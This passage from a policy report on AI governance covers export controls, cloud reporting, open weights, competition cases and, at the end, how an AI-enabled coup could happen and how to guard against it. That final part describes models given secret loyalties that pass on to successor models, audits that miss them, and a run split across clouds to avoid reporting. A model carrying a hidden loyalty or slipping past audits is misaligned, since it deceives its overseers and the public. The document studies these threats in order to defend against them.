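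Export controls do even less to prevent misuse. A gang that needs only one server can legally buy or rent it in most countries. American export law also generally exempts published information, so a developer that publishes its weights online puts them outside the system that briefly removed Anthropic's Mythos 5 from the market. Better records of where chips end up and chips that report their rough location would help, but both measures are aimed at large buyers.

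### Cloud providers and hosted access

A developer that can't import chips can rent them abroad, so the cloud company has to act instead. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Such a rule would let providers turn away customers they can't identify and would warn the government of large training runs in progress.

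Cloud companies can do part of this without reading anyone's data. *Training Compute Thresholds* points out that they can verify how much compute a customer used without disclosing how its model works. Thousands of connected chips running at full capacity for weeks show a very different pattern of use from a busy website.

A customer can hide a large training run by splitting it among cloud companies. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 of the chips described above about 29 days. If the developer does a third of the training with each of three companies, moving the partly trained model from one to the next, each company supplies only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and has nothing to report at a threshold of 10^25. Detecting the run would require a lower threshold or a regulator that adds up the companies' reports by customer. Front companies make it harder to add up the reports, and a developer with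 its own data centre avoids this reporting altogether.

These checks help less against someone who only wants to run a model. A single rented server running Kimi K3 looks like any other, and a cloud company that inspected what its customers run would be spying on hospitals and law firms as well as criminals. Identity checks would at least give the police a name to follow up after an attack.

With hosted models, the developer can see the requests, so it can check its customers and close accounts that behave like an attack framework. Criminals get round this by using stolen or fake accounts, or by buying from the resellers that the NCSC described. A reseller mixes many customers' requests in one account, so the developer can't tell who sent a harmful one and may have to cut off all of them.

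The same weakness helps foreign competitors. In connection with distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, Forkast mentions Anthropic's complaint about some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the complaint is right, checks on access to hosted models can keep open models further behind as well as stop individual criminals, because developers who can't collect those answers have to find another way to catch up. Legitimate resellers should therefore have to identify their own customers and pass on warnings, as banks do when they handle payments for other banks.

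### China's rules at home and at the border

China's government is best placed to give Moonshot orders. Its main AI rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover models that a company or university develops but doesn't offer to that public. Providers must use lawful training data, stop illegal content when they find it and retrain the model to prevent such content from recurring. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms.

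A 2024 technical standard for those assessments already requires a company to reject a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. The company's model must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it ought to refuse. But the standard mostly covers political content, discrimination, commercial wrongs and personal rights, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking into foreign hospitals' computers. The measures also contain little about developers that publish weights for people abroad.

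On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

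The draft would apply controls before a model's weights are published, which is the right point for preventing misuse. A Chinese company can cut off a foreign customer of its API, but it can't recall published weights. The ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims and said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. But the licence would also let Beijing keep China's best models from rivals or release them in exchange for concessions, and a simplified procedure may involve no testing.

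### Weighing open weights against limits

Open weights protect people who depend on AI from the companies that supply it. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, adapt the model to its work, and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. Customers of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had no such protection in June, when the American government effectively took both off the market. Open models also give buyers an alternative to the largest suppliers.

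Researchers need a model's weights for some safety work, such as examining what happens inside it. That includes searching for hidden behaviour, which a developer might not want outsiders to find. Moonshot argues that open access also helps defenders who check old code that seldom gets a security review, and who often can't pay for a frontier model or get onto a list of vetted firms.

Another argument against limits is that they come too late. Lawfare describes open models as already "extremely useful" for various hacking tasks. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, criminals could already download V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test, so withholding K3.1 Pro would have kept little from anyone.

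That reasoning would justify almost any release, though, because each new model is only a small step beyond the last. Moonshot's stated principle has a similar flaw. The company doesn't want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and notes that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If closed models keep improving, the principle would allow open models to reach any level of danger three months after closed ones do.

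A lag between closed and open models helps when defenders can use the time. A software maker with early access to a strong closed model can find and patch its own software's flaws before an equally strong open model arrives, although three months is a short time for a hospital that still runs ten-year-old equipment. Nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen in that time. Limits on open weights should therefore be strictest for biological weapons, with a fixed cap on the relevant abilities of published models. For hacking, a required delay based on how quickly defenders install patches would preserve more of the benefits of open models.

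Either limit would restrict Amazon before Moonshot. If only Western governments adopted one, the strongest downloadable models would be Chinese, and European hospitals and criminals would both use them.

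## Limiting market power over models, chips and cloud computing

A hospital that uses an open-weight model does not have to depend on the company that trained it, but still depends on the companies that supply the computers it runs on. At several points in the AI supply chain, customers have only one or two realistic suppliers. Governments can use competition law to stop those suppliers from shutting out rivals, or spend public money on alternatives.

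### Where control sits in the supply chain

The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to manufacture chips that Nvidia and others design. Cloud companies buy the chips and rent out computing power, which developers use to train models. Search engines, phones and messaging apps then bring the models to users.

| Layer | Largest suppliers | What keeps rivals out |
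|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | Decades of engineering and highly specialised parts |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, around 90% of the most advanced chips | Factories that cost tens of billions of dollars |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, 83% by value | Software written for Nvidia's chips, and scarce factory capacity |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 28%, Microsoft 21%, Google 14% | The cost of data centres, and the difficulty of switching |
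| Frontier models | OpenAI and Anthropic, together 15–20% of the AI computing power in use | The cost of training, and access to chips |
| Distribution | Google, about 90% of US web searches | Default settings and users' habits |

The cloud figures are worldwide market shares from *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026). In Europe, the major US providers had 65% of the market in 2024 and European providers had 15%.

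Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated. In chips, Nvidia's share alone contributes 83² = 6,889. In cloud computing, the three largest companies contribute 28² + 21² + 14² = 1,421, and the rest can add at most 473 because none is bigger than Google, the third largest. The cloud market is therefore near the threshold, while the chip market is far above it.

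Fixed costs explain much of this market power, since a company has to spend billions on a chip factory or a training run before it earns anything from it. The shortage of computing power makes the problem worse. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, and part of another, from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

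Cloud companies also invest in the developers that rent from them. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that such partnerships can require a developer to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. Smaller cloud companies can't compete for that spending, even with lower prices.

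The model layer is less concentrated than the publicity around it suggests. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry. If they start with 20% between them and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, then:

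share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

That comes to 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and chip production may not keep up. Still, a regulator that waits for a developer to dominate the market may have only a few years to prepare.

### Merger control and deals that are not mergers

Large acquisitions normally require advance notice to competition authorities, which can then try to block them. ProMarket calls a deal that avoids this requirement a "quasi-merger". The buyer licenses a start-up's technology and hires its managers and engineers, but the start-up remains a separate company.

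Nvidia made a deal of this kind in December 2025 with Groq, which designs chips for running trained models. The deal was worth $20 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s $20 Billion Groq Deal Queried by Warren, Blumenthal* (2026). Nvidia got a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, and Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and chief operating officer, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia, according to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*. Other companies can still license the technology, but some of the people best able to improve it now work for the market leader.

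The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon afterwards into whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid review. It has sent Nvidia a formal request for information and could seek fines, but it probably won't force the company to undo the deal, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. A company that fails to report a merger risks a civil penalty of about $53,000 a day. A year of penalties would cost Nvidia about $19 million, or 0.1% of what it paid.

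Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) pointed out that US agencies can review such deals under general antitrust law even if nobody has to report them. It also noted that Nvidia had made a similar deal with the start-up Enfabrica in September 2025. But when an agency learns of a deal from the news, the engineers have already changed jobs by the time it starts its review. The agencies have also been in some turmoil. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division announced her departure in February after less than a year in the job.

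Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a more flexible definition of a merger. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and agreed a licence with it, the CMA decided in 2024 that this counted as a merger, although it then cleared the deal. But in March 2025, after 15 months, it concluded that it had no power to investigate Microsoft's much larger partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and had not since increased that to control. An investor that increases its influence in small steps may therefore never trigger a review.

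The European Commission is revising its merger guidelines. Under the spring 2026 draft, it may more readily challenge deals that entrench a dominant position, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines*. The draft sorts market shares into bands. The "high" band ends just under 50%, according to Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, and Nvidia's share of AI chips is well above that. But the guidelines only change how the Commission judges mergers it already has the power to review. To cover future deals like Groq's, legislators would have to require companies to report any deal that combines a licence with hiring, say, a third of a start-up's technical staff.

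### Meta, WhatsApp and the abuse of dominance

EU law allows a company to dominate a market but not to abuse that position, for instance by shutting rivals out. The clearest AI case so far is Meta's treatment of competing AI assistants on WhatsApp. Until January 2026, people could use WhatsApp to message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

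On 15 October 2025 Meta banned general-purpose AI assistants other than its own from the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp. The European Commission opened an investigation in December. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. On 9 June the Commission issued an interim order requiring Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It was only the second such order under procedural rules that date from 2003.

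The order came 237 days after Meta announced the ban, which is fast for competition law but slow for a start-up that has lost its customers. It lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. Meta said it would appeal and accused the Commission of letting "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, according to Chan (2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission has since published the full decision, in which it rejects Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. It has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

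Meta has a point about who benefits, since the order helps OpenAI as well as Luzia. But Meta has strong reasons to obey. It can be fined up to 10% of its yearly turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Based on its 2025 turnover of about $201 billion, those limits are about $20 billion and $27 million a day. The AI Act generally caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover and doesn't clearly allow daily penalties.

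In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the Justice Department's case against Google over web search. A federal judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 the judge banned exclusive distribution contracts for both Google's search engine and its Gemini assistant, and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. But he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. Both sides appealed in early 2026, more than five years after the case began.

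### The Digital Markets Act and the cloud

The EU passed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in 2022 to avoid such long cases. It lists types of digital service, including search engines, messaging apps and cloud computing. It imposes fixed duties on "gatekeepers", the companies that businesses depend on to reach users, without requiring the Commission to prove an abuse first.

A company normally becomes a gatekeeper if it has either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Cloud companies escaped designation for years because they mostly sell to organisations, which made their individual users hard to count. But the Commission can designate a company below the thresholds after a market investigation. It opened separate investigations into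 Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure in November 2025, and designated both on 8 December 2026.

The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives businesses' dependence on AWS and Azure as the main reason for the decision. The services' proprietary technical features make it hard for a business to leave, and large investments in AI services reinforce the effect. The companies have until June 2027 to comply. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* that Amazon says it will challenge the decision in court and Microsoft complains that the Commission left out Google Cloud.

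Kirkwood identifies two duties that fit cloud computing well. Gatekeepers may not restrict users from switching between the software services they reach through the platform, and must let users move their data out continuously and in real time. Few of the other duties suit cloud computing, because legislators had consumer platforms in mind. A third investigation, into whether the DMA can deal with the problems of the cloud market, is still open.

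To switch cloud providers, a customer needs to move its software as well as its data. A company that sells software to hospitals could copy its patient records from Azure to a European cloud, but it would have to rewrite every part of the program that relies on Azure's own features, which may cost more than switching saves.

AI models and chatbots aren't on the DMA's list, so to designate a chatbot the Commission would have to treat it as a search engine or a "virtual assistant", which are both listed. Size wouldn't be an obstacle for ChatGPT, since OpenAI reported that its search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025. A model that a developer sells only to businesses through an API fits neither category. The Commission can also regulate AI through services the DMA already covers. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google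 must give rival AI assistants access to the Android features that Gemini uses.

Britain has a similar law but writes separate rules for each company. The CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025. That status covers the AI summaries above search results but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of those summaries while still appearing in ordinary search results. Tailored rules should fit AI products better than a fixed list, but they take longer to write and give the company more to negotiate over.

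### Public computing power and other alternatives

Competition law can open a market to rivals but can't create them. The EU therefore plans seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres that would cost about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

Epoch AI expects worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. At one dollar to the euro, the whole European plan equals about 11 days of that spending. OpenAI alone expects to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

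The Commission has described a gigafactory as having around 100,000 of the most advanced AI chips. Seven gigafactories would have around 700,000, each perhaps two and a half times as powerful as Nvidia's H100, the chip Epoch AI uses as its unit of computing power. Together they would equal roughly 1.75 million H100s, about as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power every year.

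So the gigafactories won't end Europe's dependence on American developers for frontier models. They could do a lot for universities, hospitals and small companies that want to adapt an existing model or test one for hidden behaviour, which takes far less computing power than training one. But much of the money will probably go to Nvidia, which dominates the chip market. Whoever allocates time on the machines will also have power over the people who need it, so the rules for access should be public and an independent body should apply them.

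Interoperability costs governments much less. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers to switch providers, which removes one obstacle for the hospital software company. Common standards for connecting models to other software would remove a second by letting customers replace one developer's model with another's in days.

Governments can also fund open models. Some open models are only a few months behind the best closed models, so a customer facing a steep price rise can switch to one, though publishing the weights carries the misuse risks already described. An open model puts competitive pressure on developers but hardly any on cloud companies, which earn money from hosting it.

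### What European experts recommended

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked AI policy specialists which problems Europe should tackle first. They used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey meant to bring out disagreements and policy options rather than push the panel towards consensus.

In April 2024, 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions were invited to take part in the survey, and 29 did. The 22 respondents in the first round were asked to rate how likely and how desirable various developments were, rank problems and explain their answers. The second round had 19 respondents, including 12 from the first, and focused on specific policies. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

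Twelve of the 22 respondents (55%) named the concentration of power in the largest US-based AI companies as a gap in the EU's approach, more than chose any other gap. Ten (45%) chose each of three others: too few ways for citizens to take part, weak international bodies and too little investment in shared AI resources. With so few respondents, another panel could easily have ranked the gaps differently. The answers are better evidence that informed Europeans took concentrated power seriously in 2024 than that they agreed it was the biggest gap.

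The panel strongly supported public digital infrastructure for AI and stricter antitrust rules for gatekeepers. Some members thought small interventions, such as giving start-ups computing time, couldn't correct a market that tends towards monopoly. They suggested breaking up the monopolies or building a "CERN for AI", modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. One respondent wanted it to have €100 billion over ten years, or €10 billion a year, which is about 1% of current private spending.

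The panel was less keen on creating large European AI companies. One respondent argued that they would "be subject to the same competitive dynamics as US companies". Others warned that public money for European start-ups could benefit the American cloud companies whose services those start-ups use. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that the EU should regulate chips and computing power directly, below the study's lowest threshold for consensus.

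### Does more competition reduce political power?

A supplier that a government depends on has political influence even if it never makes a threat. A Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, health care, schools and policing, according to Kirkwood. A government that can't operate for a week without one company will hesitate to fine it. If ministries could move to another cloud within a month, the company would lose much of that influence, whatever its market share.

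Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, in *Political Power and Market Power*, compared American mergers with lobbying records from 1999 to 2017 and found that lobbying spending tended to rise after companies merged. The mergers may not have caused the rise, since companies planning to expand may both merge and lobby more. But merging could also give companies more reason to lobby. A company with a tenth of a market gets a tenth of the benefit from a favourable law, so it has less reason to lobby for one than a company with nine-tenths.

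Competition policy reduces companies' political power much less when rivals want the same thing. Large AI developers can lobby together against a safety rule that would cost them all money. Most remedies also leave a company as rich as before, so an order that greatly increases competition may do nothing to reduce the company's political influence. Meta, for example, has to allow rival assistants on WhatsApp, but it keeps its revenue, its users and its control over what billions of people see.

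Competition law also does not address secret control of a model by a small group of executives or by a government. It can even strengthen a government, because officials could approve a merger or decline to break up a company in return for political favours. Independent authorities, published reasons for decisions and appeals to a court limit that danger.

Competition policy is therefore most useful against the political power that a company gains from being impossible to replace. Authorities that want to reduce that power should measure how long customers would need to switch providers, starting with services that governments and hospitals can't do without.

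### More rivals and a faster race

Some people who worry about misuse would prefer fewer frontier developers, because more competitors give each developer more reason to skip a test in order to launch first, and because any additional developer might be careless. If each developer independently had a 5% chance per year of carelessly releasing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be 14% with three developers (1 − 0.95³) and 26% with six.

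The objection is a good one, but a government can also reduce the risk from each developer. If enforced safety rules halved that risk to 2.5%, six developers would be about as risky as three were before. One member of the Delphi panel similarly wrote that "competition and market dynamics make self-regulation wholly unsuitable". Rules that no company can gain by breaking become more necessary as competition increases.

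Having few developers doesn't guarantee care either. There were at most ten frontier developers in 2026, and models from two of them broke into other organisations' systems. A single developer with no rivals would feel less pressure to hurry, but outsiders would have no comparable model to check its claims against and no alternative if it proved reckless.

Most of the measures above don't increase the number of frontier developers. Letting a hospital switch cloud providers, or letting a small developer offer its assistant on WhatsApp, gives customers more choice without leading to another frontier training run. But breaking Nvidia's hold on the chip market would make chips cheaper, which would help every developer train larger models sooner. A government would need working limits on dangerous models before trying this.

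Competition law can also discourage developers from being cautious. If rival developers agreed to delay their next models, an authority might treat the agreement as a cartel, since it would restrict supply just as a secret deal to raise prices would. The developers could argue that the safety benefits justify the agreement, but they would have to take the legal risk before knowing whether that argument would succeed. A government can remove that risk by requiring the delay itself, or by approving a narrow agreement that covers safety but not prices or customers.

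## Preventing company leaders or governments from using AI to seize power

Competition law does little to constrain company insiders or governments. In the extreme case, a small group could use AI to stage a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, that this could happen even in established democracies. They worry most about the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

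### How a few people could do without supporters

Rulers still depend on soldiers, police and officials who may refuse an unlawful order. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

Obedient AI systems and robots would remove that check, and leaders could acquire them without planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a foreign rival hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders. This would be dangerous even if the army replaced only some of its soldiers, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene.

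Secret loyalties could give someone control of an army's robots even if the army insisted that the robots obey the law. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced its researchers with AI systems that do whatever she asks. She tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to her, and that model passes the loyalty on when it helps to build its successor. The army eventually buys robots designed by one of these later models. The robots pass every test and obey their officers until the chief executive tells them to stop obeying.

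A group with exclusive access to the most capable AI might be able to seize power without selling anything to the army. It could hack weapons the army already uses, or design and build its own before anybody noticed. It could also gain power more slowly through politics, using AI to get better advice than its opponents on propaganda, alliances and gaps in the constitution. Exclusive access would make it easier to give AI systems secret loyalties, because outsiders with weaker AI would struggle to find what stronger AI had hidden.

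Forethought roughly estimated how much work a leading company's AI could do in 2030. If AI could do human work with as little computation as a human brain uses, the company could run 1 to 10 billion copies. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times as many as an employee, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Nobody knows whether AI will become that efficient, but even if it needed a hundred times as much computation, the copies would do the work of at least 50 million people, more than any army employs.

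### Which parts of the argument have evidence behind them

Forethought acknowledges that the argument depends on AI far more capable than today's. It concerns systems that surpass top experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. Hacking is the most advanced of these capabilities, since models broke into several organisations' systems during tests in 2026. No army has robots that could replace its infantry.

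Institutions would also have to hand the work over to AI. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, so governments do adopt these models for sensitive tasks. But adopting a model falls far short of replacing the staff who use it, and they can still refuse an order or report it.

Evidence on secret loyalties has grown since Forethought made its argument. In April 2025, Forethought considered the deception that researchers could train into models to be basic and easy to discover. A year later, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reported that auditors without inside access mostly missed a planted loyalty, while checks of the training data found the tampering.

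The idea that one group will have exclusive access has less support. Forethought expected rising costs to reduce the number of frontier projects, but several companies still compete, and the best open-weight models trail public closed ones by months. But a lead of a few months could matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development. Companies also use their strongest models internally before anyone else can.

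Forethought accepts the objection that a leader powerful enough to stage a coup could remove the safeguards first, but expects safeguards to help anyway. Some can't be removed without another party's consent, and many leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. Nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to agree to limits early. That reason weakens once a leader can see that they will be the one in that position.

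A harder objection is that weapons able to refuse orders are also dangerous. A model that misclassified a lawful order as illegal could leave a country undefended, and the company that wrote the model's rules would gain influence over military decisions. Rules for military AI must therefore block a coup without giving the developer a veto over ordinary operations.

Even if robot coups seem far-fetched, a government could use much less advanced AI to slowly weaken the checks on it. Suppose a president wants to search 10 million people's tax and business records for minor offences, so that prosecutors can choose opponents to charge. At an hour per person, the search would occupy about 5,700 full-time staff for a year, and any of them could tell a journalist. An AI system could do most of the reading, so the government would need only a handful of people and no new powers.

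### What government and military AI should refuse

Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, that government AI never serve a political party's interests, and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. A legislature could impose such rules by statute, which would make them hard to remove. A defence ministry could act faster by writing them into its contracts. Developers can also put them in a model specification, a document describing how a model should behave, which the company uses to train it.

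"Follow the law" is a hard rule to test because a president and a court may disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis, and a model may lack the information to choose between them. Narrower rules are easier to check. For example, Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to handle any uprising. Inspectors could test whether a weapon ever broke that rule in thousands of simulated situations, including cases where its commander insisted that the order was legal.

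The most extreme actions could also require several people's approval. If three officials each had a 20% chance of approving an illegal order, and they decided independently, the chance that all three would approve it would be 0.8% (0.2³). But if the president had picked all three for their loyalty, they might approve it every time. At least one approval should therefore come from someone the president can't dismiss, such as a judge.

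Armies can also divide control of their robots among many officers. Suppose three battalions of 600 soldiers each would be enough for a coup, and one robot can do the work of one soldier. If no officer could command more than 100 robots, a plotter would need at least 18 officers to take part. Each of them could refuse or raise the alarm, as human soldiers can now. The software that authenticates orders has to enforce the limit, because a limit set only in the army's regulations wouldn't stop robots from obeying an officer who exceeded it.

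An outside body should check these controls, since the army's own inspectors answer to the people the rules are meant to restrain. A legislature's audit office could hire independent teams to test the system by attacking it, and could keep its own copy of the command logs. It would also need to examine exemptions. Leaders are most likely to ask for these during a war or an emergency, so any exemption should expire within days unless the legislature renews it.

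### Checking who can change a model

Auditors looking for a secret loyalty need to do more than question the finished model. Forethought recommends giving them access to the model's internals, its training data, the code that produced the data and trained the model, and the history of changes to that code. An auditor could then ask, for example, why someone added a set of examples about one politician a week before training ended, and who approved it.

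Preventing the tampering is better than searching for it later. A company can give different teams control of different stages of development and have several people review every change to the code. Straight after training, it can also take a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters the file. An army could recalculate the fingerprint on delivery and check that it matches the original. This would reveal tampering after training but not a loyalty that someone had planted during training.

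These measures have to apply to the chief executive as well. Senior executives can ask for special access for reasons such as productivity, and few employees can refuse them. Companies could require two people from different departments to approve any use of a model without safeguards, and send a record of each approval to the board and an outside auditor.

A regulator can run an exercise to test whether a company's reviewers and auditors would catch a hidden loyalty in a model. With the board's knowledge, a trusted team would try to plant a harmless loyalty in a test model, such as a hidden preference for a fictional mayor. If the reviewers and auditors missed it, they would probably also miss a harmful one. The exercise would need strict limits, and nobody should ever release the model.

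In the EU, the AI Office could ask to see much of this material when it evaluates a model. In the United States, the defence department could require audits as a condition of purchase. But these audits would come late if the loyalty began in an internal model years earlier. Embedded evaluators could follow the whole chain of models, including those that help build their successors.

### Letting others see and use the strongest models

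Forethought wants developers to disclose what their internal models can do, who uses them and how much computing power each use takes. A large unexplained share of computing power could be the first sign that an executive is running a private project. If publishing this information would help attackers, developers could instead give it to auditors, government experts and legislators from all major parties.

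A regulator could compare these reports with records from the data centres. If a company reported that 90% of its computing power went to customers and research, but the records supported only 70%, an inspector would ask about the difference. The check would miss a small project, and it would work only if someone outside the company could read the records.

Other institutions also need access to capable AI if they are to restrain whoever controls it. A legislature that reviews a president's 2,000-page emergency plan with a much weaker model than the executive has may miss what the plan would allow. Legislators could set up their own technical office, with models from more than one company and computers that the executive can't switch off. Courts could appoint technical experts and examine secret systems in closed hearings.

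Who should have access to an AI depends on what it can do. Forethought would give almost everyone access to strategic advice, give strong hacking abilities first to people who protect critical systems, and share weapons design abilities only among several government bodies. This is difficult with a model that can do all three, because the developer has to separate the abilities with safeguards that users may bypass.

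Buying military AI from several suppliers limits the harm one compromised supplier can do, but that harm could still be large. If an army bought 30,000 robots in equal numbers from three suppliers, a secret loyalty in one supplier's robots would still affect 10,000 of them, far more than a few battalions' worth. If all three suppliers had used the same company's model to design their robots, the loyalty could affect the whole force. Procurement officers would therefore have to ask which models each supplier used, as well as who made the robots.

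Forethought therefore also suggests a human-controlled off-switch that works without the model's cooperation. Whoever held it could disable the army, so control of the switch would also need to be split among several people.

### What existing law reaches

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. The exclusion therefore covers a robot army and an intelligence agency's surveillance system, two of the uses that matter most for a coup.

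But the exclusion is for systems with an *exclusively* military or security purpose. A company that sells a general-purpose model to ordinary European customers keeps its duties under Article 55 even if an army also buys the model. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model trained only for an army, and the developer could argue that it doesn't. Police work is not excluded, so an intelligence agency's system comes under the Act if the police start using it to catch criminals.

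Since February 2025, the Act has banned some tools that a repressive government would want. Nobody may use biometric data, such as images of faces, to sort individuals by political opinion, or build face recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority. The bans don't stop an agency from using AI to read people's messages or tax records, so other laws have to control that.

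A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities. A government that wanted to misuse AI might therefore face regulators that it funds and whose leaders it appoints.

The Code of Practice's security rules protect mainly against company insiders. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk could cover some secret loyalties, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Robots that turned on the army that bought them might meet that definition if they could do enough harm in one incident, but robots that openly obeyed a president would not, because they would be under their user's control.

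| Safeguard | European law | American law |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on military AI | Left to national law | Limits on using the army at home, and Pentagon policy |
| Limits on domestic surveillance | Some AI bans, plus privacy and human rights law | The Fourth Amendment, with gaps for data that agencies buy |
| Audits for secret loyalties | No explicit duty, but the AI Office can examine models | No explicit federal duty, but a buyer can require them |
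| Disclosure of internal models | Safety frameworks, with few details of particular models | California's summaries, limited to catastrophic risks |
| AI access for legislatures and courts | No general duty | No general duty |

Constitutional law covers part of what the AI rules leave out. In 1952, the US Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. An AI company could cite that precedent if a president tried to take over its models. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids using the army to enforce civilian law, whether with soldiers or robots. But the Insurrection Act lets a president make exceptions, and the prosecutors who would enforce the ban work for the president.

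A 2023 Pentagon directive required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule was useful for preventing accidents, but a defence secretary can change a directive without asking Congress. The directive also wouldn't stop a coup planned by the person exercising that judgment.

Surveillance law generally restricts how governments collect information more tightly than how they analyse it. The Fourth Amendment usually requires a warrant for searches, and in 2018 the Supreme Court extended this requirement to long-term records of a phone's location. American agencies have nevertheless bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. AI could build a profile of every person in that data, whereas human analysts could study only a few of them closely.

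In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that mass interception of communications needs independent approval at the start, supervision while it continues and review afterwards. The EU's Court of Justice has also applied EU privacy law to telephone companies that must keep customers' data for national security. An agency exempt from the AI Act can therefore still break the law in how it obtains its data.

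### Anthropic and the US defence department

Forethought considered contracts between AI companies and governments an especially promising safeguard, partly because a government can't change a contract's terms on its own. In 2026 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested that idea.

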